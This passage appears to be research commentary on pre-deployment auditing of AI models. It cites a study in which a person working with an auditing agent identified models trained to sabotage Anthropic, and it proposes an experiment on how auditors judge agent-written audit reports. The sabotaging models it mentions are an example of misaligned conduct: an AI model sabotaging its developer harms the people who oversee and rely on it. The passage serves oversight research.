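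People and agents already work together on audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless models. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, so the person may have had little trouble judging the evidence.

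An AuditBench run can succeed with nine wrong guesses and one right one, so the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can tell which guess to believe. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to make that judgement. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how AI-written explanations of charts affect people's perceived understanding and trust. Both are worth knowing, but data scientists have misread SHAP charts while feeling that they understood them.

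A more direct test would give auditors twenty reports written by agents, ten of them with a wrong conclusion. Half of the auditors would see only the conclusions and transcripts, and the other half would also see the interpretability tool's evidence. Researchers would count the wrong reports that auditors reject and the correct ones they accept, since an auditor who rejects everything would catch every error. The results should still apply after the tool has changed several times, because they concern how people weigh evidence. Agents can't take the auditors' place in this study. They also can't show whether a dashboard leads the public to trust a chatbot appropriately or whether a beginner learns anything from PatchLens.
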